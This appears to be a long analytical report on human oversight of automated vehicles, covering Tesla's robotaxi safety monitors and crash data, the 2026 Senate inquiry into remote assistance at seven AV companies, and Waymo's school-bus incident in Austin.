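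Training can also improve decisions about when to use automation. In *Training for the safe activation of AVs matters*, drivers who read an operating manual or took a training programme made better decisions about switching the automation on than drivers with no preparation. The programme did not lead to better decisions than the manual, but drivers who took it found the decisions easier and better understood when they could use the system. That difference may matter on a busy road, where a safety driver has little attention to spare for remembering a manual.

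*A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* reports that people take over faster as they become used to automated driving. This can be consistent with the evidence on automation complacency, since practice may make someone quicker to respond to an alarm while months of reliable automated driving make the same person slower to notice a failure that sets off no alarm. Safety drivers have more need to notice these silent failures, but these experiments mostly measure how quickly people respond to alarms.

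Little is known about how long any benefit lasts. In the virtual-reality experiment, the test drive followed the training, so the experiment did not measure what people would remember after six months of uneventful supervision. The consortium recommends periodic refreshers on a closed course, with fault injection and evasive manoeuvres, because safety drivers rarely use these skills on the road. It does not specify an interval. A company could find one by repeating the same steering fault with the same drivers after one, three and six months and recording how much further the car strays.

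### Rehearsing high-risk scenarios

The International Transport Forum calls for exposing workers to high-risk scenarios so that they retain critical skills, but its example is AI engineers, not safety drivers. Engineers in such scenarios have to diagnose a fault and repair the system, and they can usually pause a simulation, examine the data and try again.

The case for rehearsal seems at least as strong for supervisors. A safety driver cannot pause the traffic to think, and may have to use a skill they haven't practised during months of good automation. The Forum also advises, more generally, setting up training programmes before critical skills erode. Studying recordings of old crashes might be enough for an engineer, but a safety driver has to practise feeling the wheel move and responding in time.

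Rehearsal is also limited because trainees expect faults, and better exercises cannot entirely remove that expectation. A trainee may face several faults in an hour on a closed course and know that more are coming, but may go for weeks without one on the road. The consortium recommends random, frequent tests of trainees' responses to make them more aware of their own attention, but even a random test takes place on a day when they expect to be tested. Injecting faults unannounced during ordinary work would be more realistic, but doing so on a public road would put other people at risk.

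## Safety monitors in the passenger seat: Tesla's robotaxis

When Tesla's first robotaxis began carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, the company left the driving seat empty and put an employee in the front passenger seat to watch the road and stop the car if necessary. Trainee safety drivers practise correcting steering faults on closed tracks, but these employees had no steering wheel in front of them to do so. Fifteen months after the launch, Tesla was running cars in the city with no employee on board and no steering wheel.

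### From the passenger seat to an empty car

The service started with about a dozen cars, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). They were Model Y SUVs running an updated version of the driver-assistance software that Tesla sells to the public. The monitors sat in the passenger seat for the first two months, according to the electric-vehicle news site Electrek. On 1 September 2025 Tesla extended the service to motorways and moved the monitor to the driving seat.

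Tesla began to withdraw monitors on 22 January 2026, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of the company. The withdrawal was slow. Tesla opened in Dallas and Houston in April, but a June count cited in Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) found only about 16 active cars in Austin, seven in Dallas and three in Houston. The same article says that in July Tesla was still not using faster routes without a supervisor in the car. On 20 August, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the Austin fleet appeared to be operating without monitors.

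On 3 September Tesla sent dozens of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or brake pedal, onto Austin's streets, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *Tesla Launches Steering Wheel-Free Cybercabs in Austin* (2026). Stanciuc's *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla's Cybercab rollout* (2026) reports that the federal regulator, NHTSA, said a day later that it was evaluating the launch. By late November Tesla had registered 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas, but riders had logged only 518 of them, according to Hale's *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (2026).

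Tesla still has people supervising its cars in some places. According to Motorhead, it cannot yet offer paid driverless rides in California. In Detroit, about two dozen Cybercabs being tested have temporary steering wheels and human test drivers, according to The Machine Record's *Tesla began testing approximately two dozen Cybercab robotaxis on public roads*.

In a March 2026 letter to Senator Markey, Tesla wrote that it had run a "fully autonomous rideshare service" in Austin since June 2025. It did not mention the monitors who had ridden in the cars for the first seven months. The description is defensible, since a supervisor on board does not change a vehicle's SAE level, but a reader could easily conclude that the cars had run without monitors from the start.

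### What a monitor could do from the passenger seat

The monitor's main control was a command to stop. In one early video, a robotaxi was pulling over to drop off its passenger when a UPS truck began reversing into the same space. The monitor tapped "Stop In Lane" on the touchscreen and the car stopped in time, as Futurism reports. Electrek (2025) describes monitors riding with their fingers on a kill switch.

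In principle, opening the door was another way to stop the car. According to Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026), the car should leave autonomous mode and park if a cabin door opens and stays open, or if a passenger unbuckles a seat belt. Tesla wrote these instructions for police and firefighters who need to immobilise a car, so they are poor evidence of how quickly an open door would stop one in traffic.

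A monitor in the passenger seat could not steer, accelerate or choose how hard to brake. If the car got stuck, the monitor could ask for help from remote staff, who can drive it at up to 10 miles an hour, or move to the driving seat. Jalopnik's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxi Rollout Is About Looking Good And Little Else* describes a monitor who got out in the middle of the road, walked round to the driving seat and drove left into a car park. Traffic was light, but this procedure would be poorly suited to an emergency.

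A stop command helps if stopping makes the situation safer and there is still room to stop. The table is based on a monitor who takes one second to recognise the hazard and press the button, and a car that then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, close to full braking. These assumptions are favourable, since recognition often takes longer and the car may brake more gently in response to the command.

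| Speed | Distance before braking starts | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 mph | 2.7 m | 0.5 m | 3.2 m |
| 18 mph | 8.0 m | 4.6 m | 12.7 m |
| 27 mph | 12.1 m | 10.4 m | 22.5 m |
| 65 mph | 29.1 m | 60.3 m | 89.4 m |

At car-park speeds, the monitor can therefore prevent a collision with something only a few metres ahead. The button cannot prevent a crash with a vehicle approaching from behind, and stopping suddenly may even cause one. Stopping also helps little when the car is already in the wrong place. Fortune (2025) reported that in launch week a passenger filmed a robotaxi hesitating at a junction and entering a lane meant for oncoming traffic. A monitor could have stopped the car there but, unlike a driver, could not have steered it back. This problem is worse on a motorway, where a car stopped in a live lane is itself a serious hazard.

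The seat also affects what the monitor can see. In January 2026 a robotaxi squeezed past a parked tow truck and scraped it with its left mirror, on the driver's side. Someone in the passenger seat would have found that gap harder to judge.

An advantage of a single button is that a monitor in the passenger seat cannot mistake the accelerator for the brake, as some drivers in the Mineta simulator study seem to have done.

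### Seventeen crashes with a monitor on board

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires companies that operate an automated driving system (ADS) in the United States to report certain crashes. They must report a crash if the ADS was in use within 30 seconds of the impact and the crash led to a death, a hospital visit, an airbag deployment, a tow, a collision with a vulnerable road user such as a cyclist, or property damage above a threshold. Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a report confidential: the software version, whether the car was within its operating limits, and the description of what happened.

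For almost a year, Tesla redacted every description of its robotaxi crashes, so outsiders could count them but could not tell whether the car had hit something or been hit. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* reports that Tesla was the only ADS operator to do this and that it argued publication would cause it financial harm. In May 2026 Tesla released the descriptions of all 17 crashes from July 2025 to March 2026. *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) reproduces them. A safety monitor was on board in every crash. The last column of this table is a judgement based on those short descriptions.

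| What happened | Crashes | Tesla's speed | Could a stop button have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another road user ran into a Tesla that was stationary or creeping forward | 7 | 0 to 2 mph | No |
| The ADS hit a kerb, pole, chain, trailer hitch or parked truck | 5 | 1 to 18 mph | Yes, if the monitor noticed in time |
| A remote driver hit a fence or a construction barricade | 2 | 8 and 9 mph | Possibly |
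| A dog or a reversing car moved into the Tesla's path | 2 | 27 and 6 mph | Possibly, though the ADS was already slowing down |
| A tyre punctured, then touched a kerb as the car pulled over | 1 | 17 mph | Probably not |

Most of these crashes were minor, and other people caused many of them. The worst injury was to a monitor, who sought medical attention after an SUV hit the car from behind at a junction in July 2025. EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) reports that Tesla added an injury and a hospital visit to a July filing five months later, probably the filing for this crash.

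The five collisions with kerbs, poles and similar objects are the most informative about the monitors, because in each one the car was moving slowly towards a stationary object. The metal chain across a car-park entrance was thin, and at 6 miles an hour the monitor would have had to react while the car was still about three metres away. The pole and the kerb were behind the car, where someone facing forwards would not naturally look.

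The two crashes under remote control show how responsibility can become unclear when a second supervisor is involved. In both, the monitor had asked for help, and a remote driver then drove the car into an obstacle with the monitor still inside. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* places the monitor behind the wheel both times. In its descriptions, Tesla mentions only that a monitor was present, and in July 2025 monitors normally sat on the passenger side. Tesla tried both positions in the same city, but nobody can use these 17 crashes to compare them without knowing where the monitors sat.

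### Why the crash rate is hard to interpret

By mid-January 2026 Tesla had reported 14 robotaxi crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. Fortune (2026) compared this with two estimates for human drivers. Tesla estimates that human drivers have a minor collision every 229,000 miles, which makes the robotaxis' crash rate about four times higher. The other estimate, attributed to NHTSA, is one crash every 500,000 miles, which makes the robotaxis' rate more than eight times higher.

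The figure of 57,000 miles describes the software and the monitor together. If the monitor catches an error in time, there is no crash to report, so the near miss with the UPS truck does not appear in the data. Five of the 17 crashes were collisions with stationary objects. If monitors prevented half of all such collisions, there would have been ten without monitors, bringing the total to 22 crashes, assuming the other 12 were unchanged. If monitors prevented nine in ten, there would have been 50, bringing the total to 62.

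Nobody can tell from the crash count which of these is closer to the truth. To find out, Tesla would have to publish every intervention, along with a simulation of what the car would have done if the monitor had not acted. Even then, the answer would depend on how well the simulation predicted other people's behaviour.

The mileage is also uncertain. NHTSA does not require companies to report how far their vehicles travel, and it warns that its crash counts are not adjusted for distance. The 800,000-mile figure is an estimate of paid miles, but at least nine of the 17 crashes happened with no passenger in the car. If the estimate leaves out driving between rides, the crash rate based on it is too high.

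Late reports can make early crash rates look too low. ArenaEV's *New data reveals how often Tesla's Robotaxis hit trouble* calculated one crash every 62,500 miles from four crashes in the first 250,000 miles. Later filings brought the total for July to September 2025 to seven, which would make the rate about one every 36,000 miles.

Comparisons with human drivers are also flawed because the two groups do not report the same events. According to EVXL, the 500,000-mile figure for human drivers counts crashes reported to the police. Few people would call the police after clipping a trailer hitch with their own mirror, but Tesla had to report such a collision to NHTSA. It would be fairer to compare only crashes above the same level of damage, on similar streets. Leaving out the seven crashes in which others ran into a Tesla would be fair only if the human figure also left out drivers who were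 hit while waiting at a light.

Tesla's cars had fewer crashes per mile without monitors than with them, but the two groups did not face the same conditions. Motorhead counts 24 crashes without a monitor in nearly 2 million miles up to the end of September 2026, or about one every 80,000 miles. The unsupervised cars had newer software, and Tesla kept monitors on board for the faster routes. The difference is therefore not evidence that monitors were useless or that they caused crashes.

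Crashes without a monitor rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September. Motorhead sees this as a deterioration, but mileage seems to have grown faster than crashes. There were nine crashes by the end of July, or one for every 42,000 of the 380,000 miles Tesla had announced that month. The 15 crashes in August and September came in roughly 1.6 million miles, or one every 107,000. These rates are rough because the mileage announcement did not coincide with the end of the month, but they suggest that the crash rate fell.

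### The dispute over withdrawing monitors

Tesla's case for removing safety monitors rests mainly on its record without them. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Fox Business) reports that in July 2026 Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice president of AI software, highlighted 380,000 unsupervised miles in six cities without a "notable" safety incident. The total had passed a million miles by early September, according to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026).

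There is a sensible argument for withdrawing monitors in stages. A company can start with monitors on slow streets, remove them where the cars do well, and keep them on faster roads until it has more evidence. Monitors kept in every car indefinitely would also provide less and less protection as they grew complacent about the automation.

But 380,000 miles is a short distance for estimating how often incidents happen. If they happen at random at an average rate *r* per mile, the chance of having none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5 per cent when *rn* is about 3. Zero incidents in 380,000 miles are therefore compatible with a true rate as high as one every 127,000 miles. That is worse than Tesla's own figure for minor collisions by human drivers, although a "notable" incident may be more serious than a minor collision.

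Elluswamy also said that any reported incidents involved other road users hitting stationary Teslas. But the federal reports for May include two minor crashes in which the Tesla was moving. In Dallas, a Tesla turned into a car-park entrance at 5 miles an hour and hit a metal chain, much as another had in Austin eight months earlier. In Houston, a remote driver steered a car into a hidden tree stump. Motorhead's count of three crashes without a monitor in May matches the three that Electrek describes for that month, so the Dallas car probably had no monitor either.

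Critics object more to where Tesla put its monitors than to their withdrawal. Electrek argued in August 2025 that the passenger seat was "purely for optics", since an empty driving seat looks like progress, and that a supervisor sitting there loses most of the means to correct an error. Jalopnik made the same point but accepted that a monitor with a stop button is safer than no monitor.

The critics seem to be right that the passenger seat had no safety advantage large enough to justify giving up the wheel and pedals. How much risk it added is less clear. Electrek itself later wrote that the arrangement "didn't add a ton of risk" while the cars kept to slower streets. The 17 crash descriptions support this, since few of those crashes called for anything a driver could do that a monitor with a stop button could not. Tesla moved its monitors to the driver's seat for motorway trips, which is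 consistent with the critics' view that a stop button is not enough at higher speeds.

Tesla also uses test drivers in high-speed tests of the Cybercab. The model had eight crashes in the two months after its launch, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that four happened in driverless service at no more than about 5 miles an hour, while the two that caused injuries happened in high-speed tests with a test driver. Speed is a much more likely explanation for the injuries than the presence of a test driver.

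Passengers in a driverless Cybercab now have a control similar to the monitor's. Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* describes an emergency-only stop button on the ceiling that signals the car to pull over immediately, ends the ride and connects the passenger to support staff. Unlike a monitor, the passenger has no duty to watch the road and may be asleep or playing a game on the touchscreen when the button is needed.

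## Remote assistants at seven companies: the 2026 Senate inquiry

A robotaxi with no employee on board has to wait or get outside help when its software cannot interpret something. On 3 February 2026 Senator Edward Markey sent 14 questions about that help to seven American companies: Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, and May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox, which work mainly on passenger vehicles. On 31 March he published their replies along with his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). The replies describe the work in unusual detail, but the companies have an interest in making remote staff sound unimportant.

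### One request from start to finish

For example, a Motional robotaxi may reach a pick-up area where stationary traffic blocks its lane. If the automated driving system (ADS) needs help, it stops safely and sends a request, with its proposed plan, to Motional's centre in Las Vegas. An agent looks at the scene through the car's exterior cameras and can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes in a row to get round the blockage. The ADS then checks its surroundings again and carries out the manoeuvre only if it can do so safely. If the agent cannot solve the problem, the car stays in a minimal risk condition and Motional may send someone to it.

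A Waymo car can send a request without stopping first, even when the ADS could confidently proceed. The ADS keeps driving while it waits. According to Waymo's letter, an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and the ADS has usually resolved the situation by then. The letter cites a video in which an agent suggests a path and the car delays taking it because a cyclist is about to ride through.

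If the connection failed, a car with a remote driver would lose its driver. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's 2023 best practice on remote assistance distinguishes remote assistants from remote drivers. Gerardo Interiano, a senior vice president at Aurora, told Markey that his company had led the work on it. Under the best practice, the ADS alone determines how to carry out an assistant's suggestion safely. The document also covers training and how assistants should respond to a triggering event.

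This rule makes clear who steers, but an assistant who suggests a path still decides where the car goes unless the ADS rejects that path.

### What remote staff may do, and where they work

The table combines the companies' letters with figures they later gave Markey's office. Latency is one-way.

| Company | Powers of remote staff | Location | Driving licence | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Texas and Pennsylvania | US | Not given |
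| May Mobility | Approve the vehicle's proposals or suggest others | Michigan | US | Usually 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Approve plans, suggest paths, direct the car to move or stop | Nevada | US, with a few exceptions for disability | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | US | US | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the car's path, drive it at up to 10 mph | Texas and California | US, held for at least three years | Not given |
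| Waymo | Give advice; a US team can prompt a stopped car to move at 2 mph | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | US or Philippine | Median 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | US | US | 333 ms at worst |

Remote assistants' job titles vary even more than their powers. Motional told Markey that it "does not utilize Remote Assistance Operators", but described "Remote Vehicle Assistance" agents who do much the same work. Zoox calls its remote assistants "TeleGuidance tacticians".

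Tesla gives its remote staff the most control. They can change the destination, lock or unlock the doors, restart the car's systems and move it a short distance forwards or backwards. As a last resort, they can drive it. They can take control only when the car is moving at 2 miles an hour or less, and the car then limits their speed to 10. Tesla says remote driving lets staff promptly move a car out of a bad position instead of waiting for a first responder or an employee to reach it. The speed limit makes collisions milder, since a car at 10 miles an hour has a ninth of the energy it has at 30, but Tesla's cars have still crashed twice under remote control in Austin.

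Waymo's 2-mile-an-hour tool is for cars that have stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to creep forward at a fixed steering angle until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training. It seems to be a borderline case of remote driving, because the agent orders the car to move but doesn't steer it continuously.

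### How Waymo organises the work

Of the seven companies, only Waymo said how many remote staff it had. In February 2026 it kept about 70 agents on duty at all hours for 3,000 cars, which would take nearly 300 people working 40 hours a week, before allowing for holidays and sickness. About half the agents are in the United States and half in the Philippines, where contractors oversee them under Waymo's supervision.

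Waymo's agents qualify separately for each type of request. The simplest tasks include checking whether a car is empty or clean, and harder ones include suggesting a path round an obstacle. Software passes each request to a free agent with the right certificate, and agents can open only the tools they have qualified to use. If one of the four centres fails, the others take over its work.

Waymo's US-based Event Response Team, made up of its most senior agents, handles crashes, collects data for regulators and arranges towing. Overseas staff therefore do not handle the most complex emergencies, which weakens the objection to using them. But Waymo did not specify which of the other tasks overseas staff do, so it is unclear how often agents in the Philippines suggest paths to cars in the United States.

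In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the programme and visited one of the centres for several days. Waymo reports that the audit confirmed it complies with the consortium's best practice. This is useful evidence that Waymo has suitable procedures and that staff follow them, but it does not show how often their advice is wrong.

The staffing figures are also becoming outdated. Waymo served six American cities in February, and by August it was deploying cars to 15, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

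### Training, shifts and pressure to be quick

| Company | Training | Shifts and breaks | Performance review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Coursework, shadowing, assisted practice, skill assessments | 12 hours, day or night; lunch and other breaks away from the desk | Performance metrics, recorded sessions, investigation of errors |
| May Mobility | Several days of basic training, simulations, certification, then supervised work with live vehicles | 8¼ hours including lunch; 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked | Screen recordings, a database of interactions, live observation |
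| Motional | About 60 days in the classroom, on a closed course and on the job | Not given | Success rate, time to connect and to resolve a request |
| Nuro | Structured qualification programme | Not given | Continuous monitoring, logs of every interaction |
| Tesla | Classroom and behind-the-wheel training, simulated cases, sign-off by a team leader | Typically 7½ hours of active work; two 15-minute breaks and a 30-minute lunch | Weekly audits of selected sessions |
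| Waymo | Lectures, shadowing, simulations of real events, a test for each type of request | About 9 hours; agents can log out for a break | Correctness, handling time, monthly coaching |
| Zoox | Training to California's requirements, with more when tools or service areas change | Regular breaks; lengths not given | Tests, audits, live supervision |

Motional was the only company to give a full training period in its letter, at 60 days. The safety operators at Milton Park received two days of training, although they were experienced bus drivers and had the controls in front of them. Waymo did not say how long its training lasts, but it retrains and recertifies all agents every six months, which few companies have promised for their safety drivers.

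Aurora's specialists alternate between four working days a week and three, so their 12-hour shifts average 42 hours a week. That total is ordinary, but the shifts are unusually long, especially for night work. At May Mobility, the ten-minute breaks and lunch add up to 80 minutes. Neither company gave evidence that its schedule keeps people alert. Experiments on the vigilance decrement apply only partly to this work, because most assistants wait for a request instead of watching for rare hazards. But waiting can also be tiring, and when a request arrives, the assistant must understand an unfamiliar scene within seconds.

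The companies also differ in how they treat tired staff. Aurora offers time off for fatigue and forbids retaliation against anyone who reports it. May Mobility takes exhausted agents off duty and describes this as non-disciplinary. Tesla's staff do not have to continue working if they report symptoms of fatigue, but Tesla adds in its letter that "drowsy or fatigued driving" may lead to dismissal. An employee who has been struggling with fatigue for an hour might not know which of these rules applies.

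Motional and Waymo measure how quickly agents work and whether they succeed. Speed matters because passengers are waiting and a stopped car may be blocking a road, but a speed target could discourage agents from taking a second look at a confusing scene. Waymo decertifies agents immediately for mistakes and requires remedial training before they return, which gives them a reason not to rush. May Mobility turns poorly handled sessions into simulations that other agents can practice on.

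### The number no company would give

Markey's office reached five findings:

1. No company would disclose how often its remote staff help its vehicles.
2. Waymo is the only company with remote assistants overseas.
3. Waymo is the only company where a substantial share of them have no US driving licence.
4. Latency varies widely, and each company sets its own limit.
5. Every company claimed that its ADS would ignore dangerous advice, but a federal investigation into a Waymo car that passed a stopped school bus casts doubt on this.

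The first finding matters most, because people outside the companies cannot judge how much the vehicles depend on remote assistants without knowing how often they are used. Markey had asked for the number of sessions per mile or trip and the share in which human input changed the driving plan. Waymo called this information a trade secret. It also argued that the number of requests reveals little about its ADS, which resolves "a vast majority" of them before an agent answers. May Mobility replied that the numbers could mislead because companies do not measure them in a standard way.

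Waymo's last argument is a good reason not to publish the number of requests alone, but it doesn't justify withholding the share of requests that changed the plan, which would show how often human advice made a difference. Differences in measurement are also a problem, but companies could publish their definitions with the numbers.

Waymo's staffing allows only a very rough estimate of how often its cars request help. The cars drove about 4 million miles a week, and 70 agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, or one hour for every 340 miles. If a request takes 30 seconds and agents are busy half the time, each agent answers 60 an hour, or one for every six miles driven. If agents are busy for only three minutes an hour, they answer one for every 57 miles. The staffing figures are consistent with both rates, and some of the 70 agents deal with crashes instead of ordinary requests.

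Motional said that about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6 per cent by 2026. It attributes the change to better lane changing and avoidance, but the share would also fall if other kinds of request increased. If 900 of 1,000 interactions in 2022 concerned obstacles, for example, the total would have dropped to about 106 if the other 100 stayed constant, but risen to 15,000 if the 900 did. Motional's explanation makes a fall in the total more likely, but the percentages cannot confirm it.

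Markey's office argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy. Whether it would depends on what they claim, since a vehicle can be at Level 4 however often it receives advice. The frequency of help affects safety more directly. Each answer that affects the car's plan is another opportunity for human error, and a fleet that often needs help will need a lot of it at once if something disrupts a whole city, as happened to Waymo during a power cut in San Francisco. Zoox monitors how busy its assistants are and can bring in more of them, move sessions to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available, so the size of its service depends partly on its remote staff.

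### Whether a foreign licence matters

Markey's office considers a US driving licence the most basic requirement for anyone who influences a vehicle on American roads, because the holder has passed an exam on the rules. Waymo's agents in the Philippines hold Philippine licences instead. They must also have clean driving records, pass drug tests and speak English at upper-intermediate level. Waymo trains them on local road rules and tests them on each task.

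Knowledge of American traffic rules matters for someone who tells a car whether it may pass an obstacle, but a driving licence is only moderate evidence of that knowledge. States issue their own licences and some of their traffic laws differ, so an assistant who passed a test in Michigan years ago may not know a rule in Texas. Much of a driving test also covers handling a car, which remote assistants don't do.

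Motional makes an exception for a few agents who could not obtain a driving licence because of a physical disability. Markey's office regards this as "markedly different" from Waymo's policy. The distinction is fair, but it implies that someone can be competent to advise a car without a licence to drive one. A better safeguard than a licence would be an exam on the traffic laws of each place an assistant serves, with an outside body checking the results. Waymo's own tests may already come close to this, but it has not published the questions or pass rates.

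Aurora requires driving licences partly so it can check applicants' driving records and exclude people with serious offences. Waymo requires at least five years of clean driving history, but records from two countries may not include the same offences.

The senator's office has other objections to overseas centres, including foreign data protection laws and added cybersecurity risks. Waymo replies that it encrypts communications, manages every device its agents use and bans personal electronics from the operations floor. Members of both parties have raised concerns about remote staff abroad. In February the Office of Representative Buddy Carter (2026), a Republican, released a letter urging the Transportation Department to investigate the practice.

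### How fast advice has to arrive

Markey's office wrote in its February letter that a latency of 300 milliseconds can reduce performance in remote driving. In its March report, the office went further, writing that research suggests such a delay can make remote driving dangerous. It acknowledged in the report that no research has identified a dangerous latency for remote assistance.

Delay matters much more in remote driving than in remote assistance. Over a connection like Motional's, it would take 380 milliseconds in total for the image to reach a remote driver and the driver's command to reach the car. A car at 30 miles an hour travels about five metres in that time. Using a centre in the Philippines for remote assistance adds about 100 milliseconds each way, which together equal 4 per cent of a five-second exchange.

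Waymo told Markey that physical distance matters much less than network distance, since its American centres are more than 1,000 miles apart and have the same latency. Markey's office replied that Waymo's own figure for overseas latency is two-thirds higher. Both arguments have some basis in physics, because a signal takes about a millisecond to travel 200 kilometres through optical fibre. At that speed, 1,000 miles adds only 8 milliseconds, while the roughly 12,000 kilometres between the Philippines and Arizona add at least 60.

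The companies' figures are also hard to compare, because some are medians or typical values and others are worst cases. Aurora's missing figure matters less than Tesla's because Aurora's staff cannot drive its trucks, and a truck that gets no answer should pull safely off the road by itself. Tesla's staff can drive its cars, so latency affects their ability to brake for a pedestrian even at 10 miles an hour. Tesla told Markey, however, that the car checks the connection quality before accepting commands.

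Several companies explained that their vehicles stop somewhere safe if they lose contact with remote staff. Markey's office thinks this shows that the vehicles rely on timely help, while the companies think it proves the opposite. They disagree partly about what the help is for. A car that can stop by itself does not need quick advice to avoid a collision, but it may need it to get out of the way of a fire engine.

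### When the ADS can refuse bad advice

All seven companies rely on the ADS to catch a remote assistant's mistakes. This should work well when the mistake conflicts with something the sensors can detect. If a cyclist enters a path after the assistant suggests it, the ADS has evidence that the assistant did not have.

A wrong answer to the ADS's own question is much harder for it to catch. Suppose it cannot determine whether a man in the road is directing traffic or hailing a taxi, and the agent wrongly says he wants a taxi. If the way past him is clear, the sensors give the ADS no reason to reject the answer.

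Probability makes the difficulty more precise. Imagine an ADS that estimates a 60 per cent chance that the man is ordering it to stop, and an agent who is right 99 per cent of the time whichever answer is correct. If the agent says that the car may go, Bayes' rule gives the chance that it should stop as

(0.6 × 0.01) ÷ (0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.99) ≈ 1.5 per cent.

The ADS would have good reason to follow the agent, even in the rare case when the agent is wrong. If it had initially put the chance that the man was ordering it to stop at 99.9 per cent, the same calculation would lower that to about 91 per cent, and it should refuse. But an ADS with that much confidence would hardly have needed to request help. The ability to refuse therefore protects well against outdated advice but poorly against an agent's misreading of an ambiguous scene.

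### What followed by late 2026

When Markey published the findings, he asked NHTSA, the federal regulator, to investigate the industry's remote assistance practices, as Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported. His office also announced forthcoming legislation on where remote staff work, their qualifications, latency and reporting. In January, before the inquiry, Markey had introduced the AV Safety Data Act, which his office said would require companies to report their mileage, unplanned stoppages and certain injuries. The stoppage data would include some cases where a vehicle got stuck, but would omit those where remote advice kept it moving.

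A bill on trucks and buses, the BUILD America 250 Act, went into more detail. The House transportation committee approved it by 62 votes to 2 on 22 May 2026. The bill would require remote drivers, and remote assistants who perform certain parts of the driving task, to be in the United States and hold a licence for the type of vehicle (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*). Aurora's specialists currently need only an ordinary car licence. Time spent monitoring an automated truck would count as driving time, which federal rules generally limit to 11 hours per shift for truck drivers. Aurora might therefore have to shorten its 12-hour shifts if regulators decided that its specialists were monitoring the trucks.

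The bill would also require the Transportation Department to set a maximum number of vehicles for each remote assistant or dispatcher, according to *Bill establishing federal rules for driverless trucks* (Cannon, 2026). Peters and colleagues describe a version in which a committee of industry, labour and safety representatives would first recommend limits. Aurora's Interiano welcomed the bill. The bill covers only commercial vehicles such as trucks and buses, so it would not affect Waymo's robotaxi assistants in the Philippines.

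Congress had not passed the bill by November, when Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, urged lawmakers to abandon it and write a new one after the elections. A California bill would set requirements for remote assistants and for technicians who attend incidents locally, with civil penalties for violations, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026), an analysis prepared for an April hearing.

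## When remote help fails: a school bus in Austin and a power cut in San Francisco

Waymo's remote assistance failed in two different ways within 23 days. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco led to more requests than the assistants could answer in time. On 12 January 2026, an assistant gave a car in Austin, Texas, the wrong answer, and the car drove past a school bus that was picking up children.

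### A wrong answer on East Oltorf Street

At about 7:55 am, a westbound school bus stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms, the folding stop signs on the driver's side, were out. A Waymo with nobody in it was coming the other way. The street has two through lanes in each direction and no central divider, and the morning was clear and dry. The sequence comes from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account based partly on video:

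1. The Waymo stopped for the bus, before any other vehicle did.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The automated driving system (ADS) sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth car passed the bus, in the lane to the Waymo's right.
5. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, replied "No".
6. The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same.

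There was no crash. Until it received advice, the Waymo was driving better than the human drivers around it. Five of them passed the same bus illegally, and NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports that the school district had mailed more than 6,700 school bus citations since August 2025.

The headline in the trade magazine School Bus Fleet, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), goes further than the NTSB did. The agency had established that the remote assistant's answer was wrong but had not determined a probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety specialist Philip Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

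### What the assistant had to see and know

The NTSB's account does not describe the images on the assistant's screen. It was daylight and the stop arms were on the side of the bus nearest the Waymo, so they should have been visible unless a passing car hid them. An assistant who saw other cars drive past might also have inferred that the signals were off.

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its lights flashing and stop arm out, including oncoming drivers on an undivided road. The assistant only had to recognise flashing red lights or an extended stop arm to answer the question, and did not need to know the law.

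The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked whether the assistant held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection meant the assistant saw outdated images. Neither a missing licence nor a slow connection seems a likely explanation. The assistant worked in Michigan, and the Waymo staff who lack US licences are in the Philippines. The stop arms were out before the question and after the answer, so even images several seconds old should have shown them.

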